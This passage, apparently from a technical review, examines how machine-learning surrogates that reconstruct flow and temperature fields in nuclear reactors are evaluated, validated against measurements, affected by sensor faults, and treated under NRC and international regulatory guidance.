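An estimate that reproduces the vortices perfectly but slightly late can have a larger error than one with no oscillation. The estimate with no oscillation has an error of 100%. The lagging estimate reaches that error at φ = 60°, one-sixth of a cycle, and 141% at a quarter of a cycle.

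The study used dynamic time warping to separate timing from shape. This method stretches and shifts one signal to fit another before measuring the difference. The DeepONet then did better than the Fourier neural operator, with average distances of 4.8 against 6.0 at the lower speed and 5.2 against 5.8 at the higher one. The study attributes most of the DeepONet's extra error to timing. But it first rescaled all the signals to the same strength, so the test can't show whether the vortices were too weak or too strong.

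Whether a timing error matters depends on what the reconstruction is for. An engineer studying wear from vibrating tubes needs the strength and frequency of the vortices but not the exact moment when each one passes. For that purpose, comparing the reconstructed strength and frequency with their true values would be more useful than either score.

### The quantity an engineer uses

Pressure drop across the tubes is a basic quantity in the design and monitoring of a steam generator. All four networks in the steam-generator study predicted it to within 5%, even though one had a pressure-field error of 26.7%. The pressure drop is the difference between the average pressures at the inlet and outlet, which lets many local errors cancel. It also depends little on the vortices, so an accurate prediction of it is almost no evidence that a network can predict vibration.

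Other quantities magnify local errors. The heat flowing into a wall depends on how steeply the temperature changes next to it. Suppose the temperature falls steadily by 10 kelvin across a layer 1 millimetre thick, and the estimate adds a sinusoidal ripple with an amplitude of 0.1 kelvin that repeats every 0.2 millimetres. The estimated temperature is never wrong by more than 1% of the total fall, but its slope is wrong by up to 2π × 0.1/0.2 ≈ 3.1 kelvin per millimetre, or 31% of the true slope.

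Shukla and colleagues calculated heat flow from their predicted fields for the 37 nose shapes. The error was 1.62% for the average over the wall but 5.29% for the peak. Their mesh for a second vehicle had only one point on the surface for every 190 in the surrounding air. When a network is trained to reduce the average error over all those points, errors at the surface have little effect on the training.

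In a water-cooled reactor, the most important derived quantity is usually the smallest DNBR in the core. An engineer can calculate it from both the true field and the reconstruction, using the same code and power distribution. A model can give nearly the right minimum at the wrong height, so errors in both size and location are worth checking. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026), which tests models of cooling failure, reports the two separately. The best of its standard models had an average location error of 15.37%.

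A small error in DNBR can change a safety decision. If the minimum allowed value is 1.30, the true value is 1.27 and the estimate is 1.33, the error is under 5%, but the reconstruction shows a safety margin when the limit has been violated. Studies should report the number of these missed violations alongside the average error. The test cases must include some near the limit, because cases far above it can't produce a missed violation.

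### A sample error table

A reviewer could ask for the following table, whose numbers are invented for illustration. They describe a network that estimates the flow in 193 assemblies at ten heights, tested on simulations left out of training. A plus sign means the network's estimate was too high. A full report would also give the same rows for a simple baseline.

| Measure | Normal operation, 40 simulations | One pump slowing down, 20 simulations |
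|---|---|---|
| Relative L2 error, whole core | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Relative L2 error, bottom layer | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Relative L2 error, other nine layers | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 99th percentile of local error | 7% | 14% |
| Largest local error in any simulation | +16% | +31% |
| Average error in the assembly with the lowest flow | +3% | +9% |
| Largest error in the hottest outlet temperature | −2 K | −6 K |
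| Whole-core error at the start and end | Steady | 1.6%, 4.4% |
| Largest error in the smallest DNBR | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| DNBR violations that the network missed | 0 | 2 |

The network missed a violation in two of the 20 pump accident simulations, even though the 3.1% in the top row might look acceptable. The zero for normal operation is also limited evidence. If the 40 simulations are independent, it is consistent with a true rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence.

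## Checking the model against real measurements and accident conditions

A table like the one above compares a network with simulations, so it would look the same if every simulation had the wrong flow pattern. Finding that kind of fault requires validation, which compares predictions with measurements. Verification checks whether a calculation does what it is meant to do. A CFD code passes verification if it solves its equations accurately, and a surrogate passes if it reproduces the CFD, but both can still predict the plant's behavior incorrectly.

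### Comparing a simulation with a measurement

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers sets out the usual comparison for CFD in its V&V 20 standard. At each sensor, the engineer calculates the difference between the simulated value S and the measurement D, along with the uncertainty of that difference:

E = S − D

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The numerical uncertainty u_num comes from the mesh and the time steps, and can be estimated by refining them. The input uncertainty u_input comes from the conditions given to the simulation, such as the power and the inlet temperature. The measurement uncertainty u_D covers the sensor's calibration and position. The squares can be added this way only if the three errors are independent.

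Suppose a CFD model gives 318.0 kelvin at a thermometer that reads 320.0. The mesh contributes an uncertainty of 0.4 kelvin, the inputs 0.8 and the measurement 0.3. Then E is −2.0 kelvin and u_val is √(0.16 + 0.64 + 0.09) = 0.94 kelvin. The range E ± 2u_val has roughly 95% confidence, so the error in the model's physics probably lies between −3.9 and −0.1 kelvin. The model is too cold at this point, though the range only narrowly excludes zero.

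With a poorer thermometer, whose uncertainty is 1.5 kelvin, u_val rises to 1.75 kelvin and the range becomes −5.5 to +1.5 kelvin. The simulation then agrees with the measurement within the uncertainty although it has not improved, so a claim of agreement means little without the value of u_val.

A sensor's stated accuracy is only part of u_D, because the sensor's position may also be uncertain, as in the Pavia research reactor. Where the temperature changes by 0.5 kelvin per centimetre, a 1 centimetre shift in position causes an error of 0.5 kelvin, five times the 0.1 kelvin stated for that reactor's thermometers.

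### Adding the surrogate's error

A surrogate's error against the plant is the sum of two differences:

û − D = (û − S) + (S − D)

Here û is the surrogate's estimate. In the example, the CFD value differs from the thermometer reading by −2.0 kelvin. The table shows the results for three possible estimates.

| Surrogate's estimate | Difference from the CFD | Difference from the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
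| 318.1 K | +0.1 K | −1.9 K |
| 319.5 K | +1.5 K | −0.5 K |
| 316.5 K | −1.5 K | −3.5 K |

The estimate of 318.1 kelvin almost exactly matches the CFD value, so it has nearly all of the CFD's error. The estimates of 319.5 and 316.5 kelvin match the CFD value equally poorly, but 319.5 is much closer to the thermometer reading than the CFD value is, and 316.5 is much further from it.

For root-mean-square errors over the same set of sensors, the two differences set limits:

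|e_CFD − e_copy| ≤ e_plant ≤ e_CFD + e_copy

The error e_CFD is the difference between the CFD and the measurements, e_copy is the difference between the surrogate and the CFD, and e_plant is the difference between the surrogate and the measurements. The CFD model of the Pavia reactor has an error of 1.85 kelvin, so a surrogate that stays within 0.1 kelvin of the CFD must have an error between 1.75 and 1.95 kelvin against the measurements.

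With sensor readings, a reconstruction network can predict conditions in the plant more accurately than the CFD model that trained it. Riva's network had an error of 1.52 kelvin, compared with 1.85 kelvin for the CFD, so its predictions must have differed from the CFD's by at least 0.33 kelvin. Tests on held-out simulations can't show whether such differences will make a network more accurate, because the readings in those tests come from the same CFD model as the training data.

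### Which readings were checks in the Pavia reactor

The Pavia reactor produces 250 kilowatts, and its water circulates because warm water rises. In 2016, experimenters recorded temperatures as the reactor went from zero to full power. Riva and colleagues simulated the same heating over five hours and trained SHRED, the recurrent network that uses recent readings from three sensors. The measurements cover only the first 100 minutes, after which the pool reached 40 °C and pumped cooling came on. The CFD model does not include this cooling.

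SHRED did well on simulated data with all its sensors in a single channel and random errors of about 5 kelvin in their readings. The paper reports an average relative error below 4% in its summary, below 2% in its results section and below 3% in its conclusions. Splitting the data at random made the test easier. The 500 snapshots came from one simulated transient and were about 36 seconds apart, so most test snapshots had a near-copy in the training data. The percentages also can't be compared directly with an error in kelvin. For water at 300 kelvin, 4% would be 12 kelvin.

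To test the networks on real readings, the researchers used two channels, Hole 3 and Hole 9, each containing a rod with eight thermometers 8 centimetres apart. They trained 20 networks on CFD data alone, each taking a different group of three thermometers from Hole 3 as input, then gave the networks the real readings and averaged their outputs. They repeated this with Hole 9. One sentence in the paper describes readings from both channels as inputs, but its table, figures and conclusions show only one channel as the input each time. The table gives root-mean-square errors in kelvin, averaged over the eight thermometers.

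| Estimate | Hole 3 | Hole 9 |
|---|---|---|
| CFD | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| SHRED with readings from Hole 3 | 1.42 (input) | 1.87 (check) |
| SHRED with readings from Hole 9 | 1.76 (check) | 1.03 (input) |

The published figure of 1.52 kelvin is the average of all four SHRED results, including those for the channels that supplied the inputs. The two results for readings the networks had not received average 1.81 kelvin, compared with 1.86 for the CFD. SHRED therefore improved on the CFD by about 2% on those readings, compared with 18% when calculated from the published figures.

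That small gain combines very different results for the channels. The error in Hole 9 fell by 13% with readings from Hole 3, but the error in Hole 3 rose by 12% with readings from Hole 9. The whole increase came from the two highest thermometers, where the average error rose from 1.84 to 3.91 kelvin. At the other six, it fell from 1.47 to 1.04 kelvin.

Cold water enters the top of the core from the part of the pool above it, which the CFD model does not include. SHRED correctly detected that the reactor was mostly warmer than the simulation and raised the simulated temperatures, but those near the top needed to be lowered. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that the correction only rescales the output. None of the training snapshots included the inflow from above, so the network had no example of the temperature pattern it causes.

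In Hole 3, SHRED's estimates differed by 1.42 kelvin from readings that its networks had used as inputs. Riva and colleagues suggest that the network treated this mismatch as noise. An operator can calculate the mismatch at the inputs at any time, without extra instruments. A large mismatch is a warning that the plant differs from the training data. A small one is weaker evidence that the two agree, because many fields can fit the same readings.

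The paper leaves comparisons with other methods to later work. An obvious baseline would be to shift every CFD temperature by the average difference between measurement and simulation at the input thermometers. The researchers recommend dividing a plant's sensors into one group that feeds the network and another that monitors its output. The monitoring group would need a sensor near the top of the Pavia core to reveal the problem there.

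Because the CFD leaves out the inflow of cold water, its velocities near the top are probably wrong too, and SHRED learned from them. The reactor has no velocity or pressure measurements that could reveal such errors.

### An engine with measured velocities

Testing reconstructed velocities requires a flow that instruments can measure over a whole region. *Machine learning benchmark for flow reconstruction in the TCC–III optical engine* (Baker, Hobley and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements from a research engine with a transparent cylinder. A laser lights up oil droplets in the air, and a camera takes two pictures to show how far they move. The dataset, EngineBench, contains over 400,000 of the resulting velocity maps. The researchers used 5,205 of them, taken at five crankshaft positions.

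They trained on three positions, monitored training on a fourth and tested on the fifth, where the piston reverses direction and the flow is especially variable. They hid strips along the edges of the test maps, so the network had readings on only one side of each gap. The same happens near a wall, where velocities are hard to measure. The table gives relative L2 errors inside the hidden strips.

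| Method | 10% of the map hidden | 25% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 45.6% | 57.1% |
| U-Net with attention | 46.7% | 59.8% |
| Generative adversarial network | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| Gappy POD | 61.0% | 65.4% |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the grid so that each filter covers more of the flow field, and passes fine detail directly to its later layers. A generative adversarial network consists of two networks, one trained to produce flow fields and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

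The U-Net's lead over gappy POD is credible because the comparison favoured gappy POD. Baker and colleagues chose the number of POD modes using the true error in the hidden strips, which would be unknown in practice.

In the visible part of the map, the U-Net's error was only 3.3%, but the network had received those velocities as input. If the visible and hidden parts had similar speeds, the error for the whole map would be √(0.9 × 0.033² + 0.1 × 0.456²) = 15%, about a third of the 45.6% error in the hidden part. With 10% hidden, the U-Net's error ranged from 22.5% on its best map to 102.6% on its worst, which is slightly worse than assuming that the air in the strips stood still.

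The networks learned from measurements, so errors in a CFD model played no part in these results. Baker and colleagues suspect that the main cause of error is air moving through the measured plane, which the camera missed because it recorded only two of the three velocity components. They consider the reconstructions good enough to show general flow patterns when 10% of the data is missing, but warn that the estimated speeds are too low. They call the results with 25% missing unreliable.

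Engineers can't train a network for a reactor core in the same way, because they have no full-scale maps of the flow at the inlet. The training data has to come from a simulation, whose errors would add to those caused by missing information.

### Filling in thermocouples during an accident test

Measurements of accidents come mainly from test facilities. The High Temperature Test Facility at Oregon State University is a quarter-scale model of a gas-cooled reactor, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In a July 2019 test, operators stopped the helium circulator and then opened valves to imitate a broken duct. Helium flowed out, nitrogen flowed in, and the core slowly cooled by conduction and natural circulation.

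Nabila and colleagues used 149 thermocouples embedded in the solid parts of the facility, so they tested the reconstruction of solid temperatures, not gas flow. They gave their networks the readings of 91 thermocouples, trained the networks to estimate another 29, and kept the last 29 for testing. The networks also received the positions of the thermocouples and the previous 20 minutes of readings. The lowest root-mean-square error was 20.5 °C, in a core whose hottest parts reached about 800 °C.

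This test held out sensors but not time periods. The training data covered the full 45.6 hours, including the accident, so the networks had already learned how temperatures at 120 other places changed at every moment of the test. This is a fair test of whether a network could estimate, after an experiment, the temperature at a place where no thermocouple was installed, but an operator who needed estimates during an accident would need a network trained before it began.

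The choice of sensors may also have lowered the errors. For each generative model, the researchers tried several random sets of known thermocouples and reported results for one they selected. They do not say how many sets they tried or whether they compared them on the test thermocouples, which would make the reported errors somewhat too low. The three selected sets had only 47 of their 91 thermocouples in common, so differences of about 2 °C between the models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

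A second test was closer to real use. The researchers trained the networks on an earlier experiment, in which circulation stopped but the helium stayed under pressure, and tested them on the broken-duct experiment. For the test, they hid the readings from 26 thermocouples and gave the networks those from the other 111 that worked in both experiments. The training data included the 26 thermocouples' earlier readings, as if these sensors had failed between the two experiments. The table gives root-mean-square errors in °C.

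| Method | Trained and tested on the broken duct | Trained on the pressurized accident |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20.5 | 49.7 |
| Generative adversarial network | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| Diffusion model | 22.6 | 42.8 |
| Similar network giving a single answer | 25.3 | 54.2 |
| Recurrent network without spatial information | 35.2 | 79.3 |
| Ridge regression | 48.6 | 64.3 |

The best error roughly doubled, although the networks were given readings from more thermocouples and had been trained on readings from the hidden ones. Ridge regression lost the least accuracy and became more accurate than the simple recurrent network. The diffusion model was still a third more accurate than ridge regression. The diffusion model's training included extra terms meant to help it carry over from one accident to the other, and testing it on a third type of accident would show whether those terms help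 more generally.

Within the single experiment, the generative models' errors also varied between thermocouples, from below 10 °C at some positions to about 60 °C at others. With 29 thermocouples and an overall error of 20.5 °C, one thermocouple with an error of 60 °C would account for 29% of the total squared error. At the harder positions, the models usually got the timing of the temperature rise right but predicted the peak temperature, which matters most for damage, less accurately.

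Thermocouple TS-1723 shows that the measurements need checking too. The three generative models estimated its reading accurately in the single experiment. In the test across accidents, they and ridge regression gave similar temperatures, all well above the recorded one. The researchers had used backup sensors and interpolation to repair some faulty channels, and they can't tell whether this was one of them. The record may be wrong, or the broken duct may have cooled that spot in a way that the pressurized accident did not.

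Nabila and colleagues have not yet tested whether the generative models' ranges contain the true values as often as they should. The errors in the second test suggest that ranges calibrated on one accident could be much too narrow for another.

### Adding off-normal cases to the training data

An off-normal condition is a plant state outside routine operation, such as a loss of coolant flow. A project led by Texas A&M University shows what can happen when the training data contain no such conditions. The project aims to monitor the steel vessel of a small gas-cooled reactor with thermocouples on the outside, to avoid drilling through the pressure boundary.

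The network builds on a result from the theory of heat conduction. In a solid without an internal heat source, the temperature and heat flow over the whole surface determine the temperature everywhere inside. Thermocouples give the surface temperature but not the heat flow. *Toward Developing Machine-Learning-Aided Tools for the Thermomechanical Monitoring of Nuclear Reactor Components* (2025) therefore estimates the heat flow from Newton's law of cooling:

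q = h(T_wall − T_surroundings)

Here q is the heat flow per unit area and h is a coefficient that describes how easily heat leaves the wall. The engineer guesses h, and the network learns a scale factor that compensates for a wrong guess. The compensation could fail if an accident changed h, for instance by changing how air moves past the vessel.

The test rig is a section of steel wall in front of three radiant heaters. Wright, Vaghetto and colleagues (2024), in *An Innovative Monitoring Technology for Reactor Vessels of Micro HTGR*, describe a version with 32 thermocouples. They trained the network on simulations with heater settings from 200 to 600 °C and tested it at 400 °C, between two of the training settings. They compared the network's output with both the simulation and the thermocouple readings.

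Switching off one heater changes the pattern of the wall temperatures as well as their level, as measurements in *An Innovative Monitoring Technology for Reactor Vessel of Micro-HTGR* (Wright, 2022) show. The contour lines on the wall's temperature map ran from 460 to 580 °C with all three heaters set to 600 °C, and from 380 to 500 °C with the middle heater off.

Aldeia Machado, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Use of Machine Learning Models*, tested the network on off-normal heating with only eight thermocouples. A version trained only on normal cases failed to reconstruct the temperatures accurately, but adding off-normal cases to the training data improved accuracy significantly. A likely reason for the failure is that under normal heating the whole temperature map depends on little more than the heater setting, so the network never had to learn how one part of the wall can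 cool while the rest stays hot.

The improvement shows that the network can learn an off-normal pattern from examples, but not that it would work for a fault that nobody had simulated. To test that, Aldeia Machado and colleagues would have to leave one type of fault out of training entirely, as Nabila's team did with the broken duct.

The project has since added more off-design cases, according to the *ASI Summary of Accomplishments* (2026), the Advanced Sensors and Instrumentation program's report on research funded by the US Department of Energy. The team validated its simulations against off-design measurements but judged the network's accuracy against simulated data. The network's error against the real wall can therefore be as large as the simulation's error plus the network's error against the simulation.

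The team has also connected the network to live thermocouples and strain gauges. When a sensor reading differs from the network's prediction, the system warns of a possible fault. The warning may be useful even where the reconstruction is poor, since readings and predictions will often disagree in an unfamiliar condition. But the cause could be a damaged vessel, a bad sensor or a case outside the training data, and the operator would need other instruments to tell which.

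### Lost, drifting and displaced sensors

A network can also fail when its input readings change without any change in the plant. An engineer can test for this before installation by altering simulated readings without retraining the network.

| Fault | How to imitate it |
|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Remove the reading, or hold it at its last value |
| Drift | Add an offset that grows with time |
| Changed scale | Multiply the reading by a constant |
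| Displaced sensor | Read the simulated field at a new position but give the network the old one |

Nabila's team tested the diffusion model with fewer known thermocouples. Its error rose from 22.6 °C with 91 thermocouples to 27.4 °C with 77 and 31.1 °C with 45, so losing the first 14 raised the error more than losing the next 32. One possible reason is that the set of 91 was a favourable selection, and removing thermocouples took away that advantage. The team lists thermocouple drift and intermittent failure as future work.

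An ensemble such as the one for the Pavia reactor could make a lost sensor simple to handle. Each of its 20 networks uses three of eight thermometers, so each thermometer feeds 7 or 8 networks on average. If one fails, the operator can ignore those networks and average the other 12 or 13. Operators might also be able to detect a drifting thermometer, because the predictions of the networks that use it would gradually diverge from the rest. Riva and colleagues did not test either idea.

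Drift is harder to notice than a lost signal, and even a small drift can matter. In the earlier heat balance, water flowing through an assembly at 88 kilograms per second warmed by 35 kelvin. If the outlet thermocouple drifts 2 kelvin too low, the apparent rise is 33 kelvin and the inferred flow is 88 × 35/33 = 93 kilograms per second. This is 6% too high, an error in the unsafe direction. The assembly flows in the APR1000 scale model had a spread of only 5.7%, so a 2 kelvin drift could hide most of the differences a reconstruction is supposed to find.

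Neutron detectors drift for a different reason. In a common type, a rhodium wire produces an electric current when it absorbs neutrons. This gradually turns the rhodium into other elements that produce much less current, so the signal falls even if the reactor's power stays the same. The Advanced Sensors and Instrumentation program describes Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulations of a pressurized-water reactor with these detectors. Ignoring the ageing of the rhodium caused errors of up to 42% in the calculated power distribution. Vanadium detectors were far less affected.

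The same simulations tested errors in the assumed fuel burnup. Ignoring burnup caused errors of nearly 25%, but misjudging it by about nine days of full-power operation was acceptable. An approximate correction for a known kind of ageing can therefore be enough. Without a correction, the error would carry over to any flow inferred from the power, because flow is proportional to power in the heat balance.

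### Virtual sensors over six operating cycles

In *Application of Feedforward Neural Networks for Virtual Sensor Implementation in Nuclear Reactors*, Wu and Conti (2026) tested neural networks on real readings from IEA-R1, a 5-megawatt research reactor in São Paulo. Each network estimates one sensor's reading from two to five other sensors, as a backup if that sensor fails. They trained the networks on a fault-free 64-hour operating cycle and tested them on five other cycles, which included emergency shutdowns and a loss of flow in the secondary cooling circuit.

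The table gives average percentage errors. The validation readings came from the training cycle, at moments the researchers had randomly left out of training.

| Estimated quantity | Validation readings | Other cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature entering the decay tank | 0.3–0.5% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Water temperature in the middle of the pool | 0.9–1.8% | 0.8–2.6% |
| Water temperature at the pool surface | 4.5–7.2% | 1.1–3.3% |
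| Reactor power | 0.5% | 30–200% |
| Radiation in an exhaust duct | 4.5–5.7% | 5.3–17.4% |
| Radiation near the water treatment system | 4.4–6.4% | 186–12,330% |

Wu and Conti conclude that only the networks for the decay-tank inlet and the middle of the pool stayed accurate in every cycle. The pool-surface network followed the general shape of the readings, but less closely. A network for the position of a safety rod missed some of the rod's movements.

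The reactor-power network had one of the lowest validation errors but one of the highest test errors. Someone had changed the scale of the power sensor after the first test cycle, so the network's estimates were consistently offset from the readings in later cycles. Periods when the reactor was off also raised the percentage error, because even a small error is a large percentage of a reading near zero. Neither problem could have appeared in validation, because the validation readings came from the same cycle as the training data.

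The exhaust-duct network had a similar offset in four of the five test cycles, with no recorded change to its sensor. Wu and Conti attribute such offsets more generally to training on a single cycle, because a relationship between sensors may hold only under that cycle's conditions. All the networks also did worse when the power was changing.

The decay-tank network, which appeared to be the clearest success, estimated the tank's inlet temperature by nearly copying the outlet thermometer. It followed a rise in temperature after the loss of secondary flow with only a short delay. Its inputs were the temperatures at the pool surface and the tank outlet, which Wu and Conti changed separately by 10%. Changing the pool-surface reading left the error at about 0.5%, while changing the outlet reading raised it to 9.8%. A fault in the outlet thermometer would therefore appear almost unchanged in the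 inlet estimate.

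## Deciding what the model may be used for

The decay-tank network in São Paulo could fill a gap in a plant's records, but it would be a poor backup in an accident that damages the thermometer whose readings it estimates. The evidence a model needs therefore depends on how people use its estimates and what happens when the estimates are wrong.

### Four uses in rising order of consequence

| Use | What a wrong reconstruction could cause | Evidence needed |
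|---|---|---|
| Design studies | Engineers pursue a poor design or drop a good one | Held-out simulations, a simple baseline, and full CFD for the leading candidates |
| Analysis submitted for a licence | The plant runs for years with less safety margin than its licence assumes | Measurements covering the full range of conditions, and a limit on the total error |
| Advice to operators, or replacement of a failed sensor | Operators take a wrong action or miss a real fault | The same, plus tests on unfamiliar accidents and sensor faults, and trials with operators |
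| Automatic control or protection | The reactor moves towards a limit, or fails to shut down, before anyone can step in | Proof of a very low failure rate, or a separate system that makes a failure harmless |

In a design study, an engineer might use a surrogate to compare 1,000 shapes for the plate beneath the core. Choosing the shape with the best prediction favours those whose performance the surrogate overestimates. If all 1,000 shapes were equally good and the surrogate's errors were random with a standard deviation of 2%, the winner would look about 6.5% better than it is. Running CFD on the leading candidates exposes this error with little extra computation. Finding errors that the surrogate inherited from the CFD would require testing a scale model.

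Reviewers have months to check a licence analysis, but an error they miss can last for years and affect every plant that uses the same method. Overstating the inlet flow would hide a loss of the margin that the plant needs when, for example, a pump fails, although it would not damage fuel by itself.

Replacing a failed sensor's reading with a network's estimate can weaken a plant's protection even when the network works as designed. Suppose four sensors measure the flow in a loop, and the reactor shuts down if any two read below 90% of normal. The flow has fallen to 88%. One sensor reads it correctly, two share a calibration fault and read 97%, and the fourth has failed. A network that fills in the fourth reading by averaging the others gives 94%, so only one reading is low and the reactor keeps running. Counting the failed sensor as a low reading would have shut the reactor down. A real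 network would use a more complicated rule than an average, but its estimate would still depend on the other three sensors.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a similar grading in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). It sorts systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. When AI helps to design or maintain safety systems, people have time to check its output, but an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety, so the regulators want a robust checking process. When AI runs control or protection, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the consequences of a failure.

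The three regulators also warn that a use can look harmless and still affect safety. They give the example of AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor does too, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. A flow reconstruction that staff use only to choose which fuel to inspect could also affect safety if it leads them to skip a damaged assembly.

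### What the NRC expects of an analysis code

NRC staff judge accident-analysis codes against the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005). The document guides reviewers and does not replace the regulations, so compliance with it is not required. A companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.203, describes the matching practices for developers (NRC, 2006). The review criteria predate today's neural networks, but most of them still apply to such models.

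| NRC criterion | What it would mean for a reconstruction network |
|---|---|
| Name the accidents and plant configurations | List the pump failures, loop flows and sensor layouts that the network covers |
| Test the frozen version submitted for review | Repeat the tests after retraining, or justify not doing so |
| Test important physical effects separately and together | Check the inlet flow and the mixing between assemblies, then the whole calculation from sensor readings to DNBR |
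| Cover the entire range of conditions in the accident | Include the lowest flows and the fastest changes |
| Analyse the effects of scale | Show how far a one-fifth-scale vessel represents the real one |
| Compare all important measured quantities | Check flow as well as temperature |
| Keep the total uncertainty below the design margin | Include the errors of the network, the CFD and the sensors |

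Comparing all the measured quantities guards against errors that cancel. If an engineer overestimates an assembly's power by 5% and the inferred flow is also 5% too high, the calculated temperature rise will still be correct, so a test against thermocouples alone would not reveal either error.

Data from operating plants usually count only as supporting evidence. The NRC says that plant instruments rarely measure in enough detail to test a specific model, though it accepts plant data if an applicant can show that the instruments do. The main evidence for reconstructed assembly flows would therefore have to come from test facilities.

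The NRC also expects a manual that gives the code's equations, the origin of its approximations and the limits within which each one applies. It distinguishes field equations, such as the balances of mass and momentum, from closure relationships, such as a formula for heat transfer, which usually hold over a much narrower range. A network trained only on data contains no field equations, so a reviewer can judge where it applies only from its training data and tests. Even if its developer documents every weight, they may be unable to explain why it estimates a low flow in one assembly.

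For some calculations, the regulations prescribe the formula. Applicants who use Appendix K, the conservative route for analysing a loss of coolant, must use F. J. Moody's 1965 model to calculate the discharge of a steam-water mixture from a broken pipe (eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations). A surrogate could not simply replace that model. The NRC also accepts realistic calculations with a stated uncertainty, which leave more room for new methods.

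### Using a reconstruction to reduce a DNBR penalty

Suppose a four-loop plant's analysis gives a smallest DNBR of 1.40 with even inlet flow, and the limit is 1.30. To allow for vortices, the analysts assume that the hottest assembly receives 10% less water than average at the bottom of the core. In this example, each 1% of missing inlet flow lowers the DNBR by 0.5%, because neighbouring assemblies make up part of the shortfall higher up. The penalty is therefore 5%, and the usable DNBR is 1.40 × 0.95 = 1.33.

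The plant's owner trains a network on CFD and uses it to reconstruct the inlet flow from thermocouple and neutron readings. The largest reconstructed flow shortfall in the hottest assembly is 4%, which suggests a penalty of only 2%. That penalty includes no allowance for error. In 59 held-out simulations, the network overstated the assembly's flow by at most 3% of the average flow, which gives a Wilks limit on its error against the CFD. The owner also needs an allowance for the CFD's error against a real vessel. In the CNP1000 comparison, that error averaged 3% and reached 9% in the worst assembly.

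| Allowance for the network | Allowance for the CFD | Shortfall to assume | Penalty | Usable DNBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4% | 2% | 1.37 |
| None | 3% | 7% | 3.5% | 1.35 |
| 3% | 3% | 10% | 5% | 1.33 |
| 3% | 9% | 16% | 8% | 1.29 |

With an allowance of 3% for each error, the penalty stays at 5% and the owner gains nothing. If the CFD allowance is 9% and the network's stays at 3%, the penalty rises to 8% and the usable DNBR falls below the limit. If the two errors were independent, the owner could combine them as a root sum of squares, which would reduce the penalties to 4.1% and 6.7%. Making the network perfect would take 1.5 percentage points off the 8% penalty, while reducing the CFD allowance from 9% to 3% would take off 3 points. The owner should therefore spend money on a better test of the CFD before a better network.

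That test would need a scale model of the same type of four-loop vessel. The held-out simulations would have to include cases with a steady vortex, an intermittent vortex and no vortex, and the owner would report the error for the hottest assembly separately. The owner would also have to show that the plant's readings are enough to tell a steady vortex from no vortex, because calibration can remove the vortex's trace from the neutron signals.

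Averaging over time could hide the drop in flow that a vortex causes. Callaway had vortices only 10% of the time. If each one reduced an assembly's flow by 8%, the average shortfall would be 0.8%, but the safety analysis has to cover the moments when the vortex is present.

Raising the penalty would require much less evidence than lowering it. If the reconstruction shows a larger shortfall than the licence assumes, raising the penalty may reduce electricity output, but it does not reduce safety. An owner could therefore start by using the network only to look for shortfalls that the licence underestimates.

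All this assumes a fixed penalty based on one analysis, which reviewers can check before the plant relies on it. If the owner wanted to drop the penalty whenever the network showed no vortex, the plant's margin would depend on a live estimate, and the network would need evidence suited to a control or protection system.

### Changes to US licensing rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The revision most relevant to surrogates would amend section 50.59, which determines when a plant's owner needs approval for a change. The NRC proposed it on July 1, 2026, in the rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Current rules can require a licence amendment simply because a better tool departs from the method in the plant's safety analysis report, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes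 Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

Under the proposal, an owner could use an NRC-approved programme for verification, validation and uncertainty to make some changes of method without prior approval. The NRC would review that programme instead of each model. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives August 31 as the deadline for public comments. In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER Magazine that the agency was aiming for commission review of a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The existing requirement applies until a final rule takes effect.

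The proposal could make surrogates much more practical, because an owner could correct or retrain one without waiting for a licence amendment each time. But engineers can follow a reasonable process and still get a wrong answer. The APR1000 study called its method reliable although its simulations did worse than assuming a uniform flow. An approved programme would catch such a case only if it required a simple baseline and a pass mark for the comparison with measurements.

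The NRC also amended its regulations in October 2026 to let commercial applicants draw on authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, calls the rule the first major change to the reactor regulations finalised under the executive order, and notes that the NRC will still evaluate safety independently. Applicants can use test data from the demonstration programmes, which could help validate a surrogate if the reactors have suitable instruments.

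Independent review is becoming narrower. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, advises the NRC on reactor hazards. A rule announced in November 2026 focuses its reviews on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise adds most, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The first neural network in a plant's safety analysis might qualify as an emerging safety issue, but a routine change of method at an existing plant probably would not.

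### Guidance on AI in nuclear power and other industries

The NRC has no separate set of rules for AI. It reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though clarification might help in some areas. Much of the other work on the NRC web page that describes this review concerns text, such as a project with French and German partners to classify event reports.

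The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the technical report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in September 2025. It covers data, testing, explainability and approaches that match the effort to the risk. Its recommendations are expert opinion, not a consensus of the member states, and the report is not one of the IAEA's safety standards.

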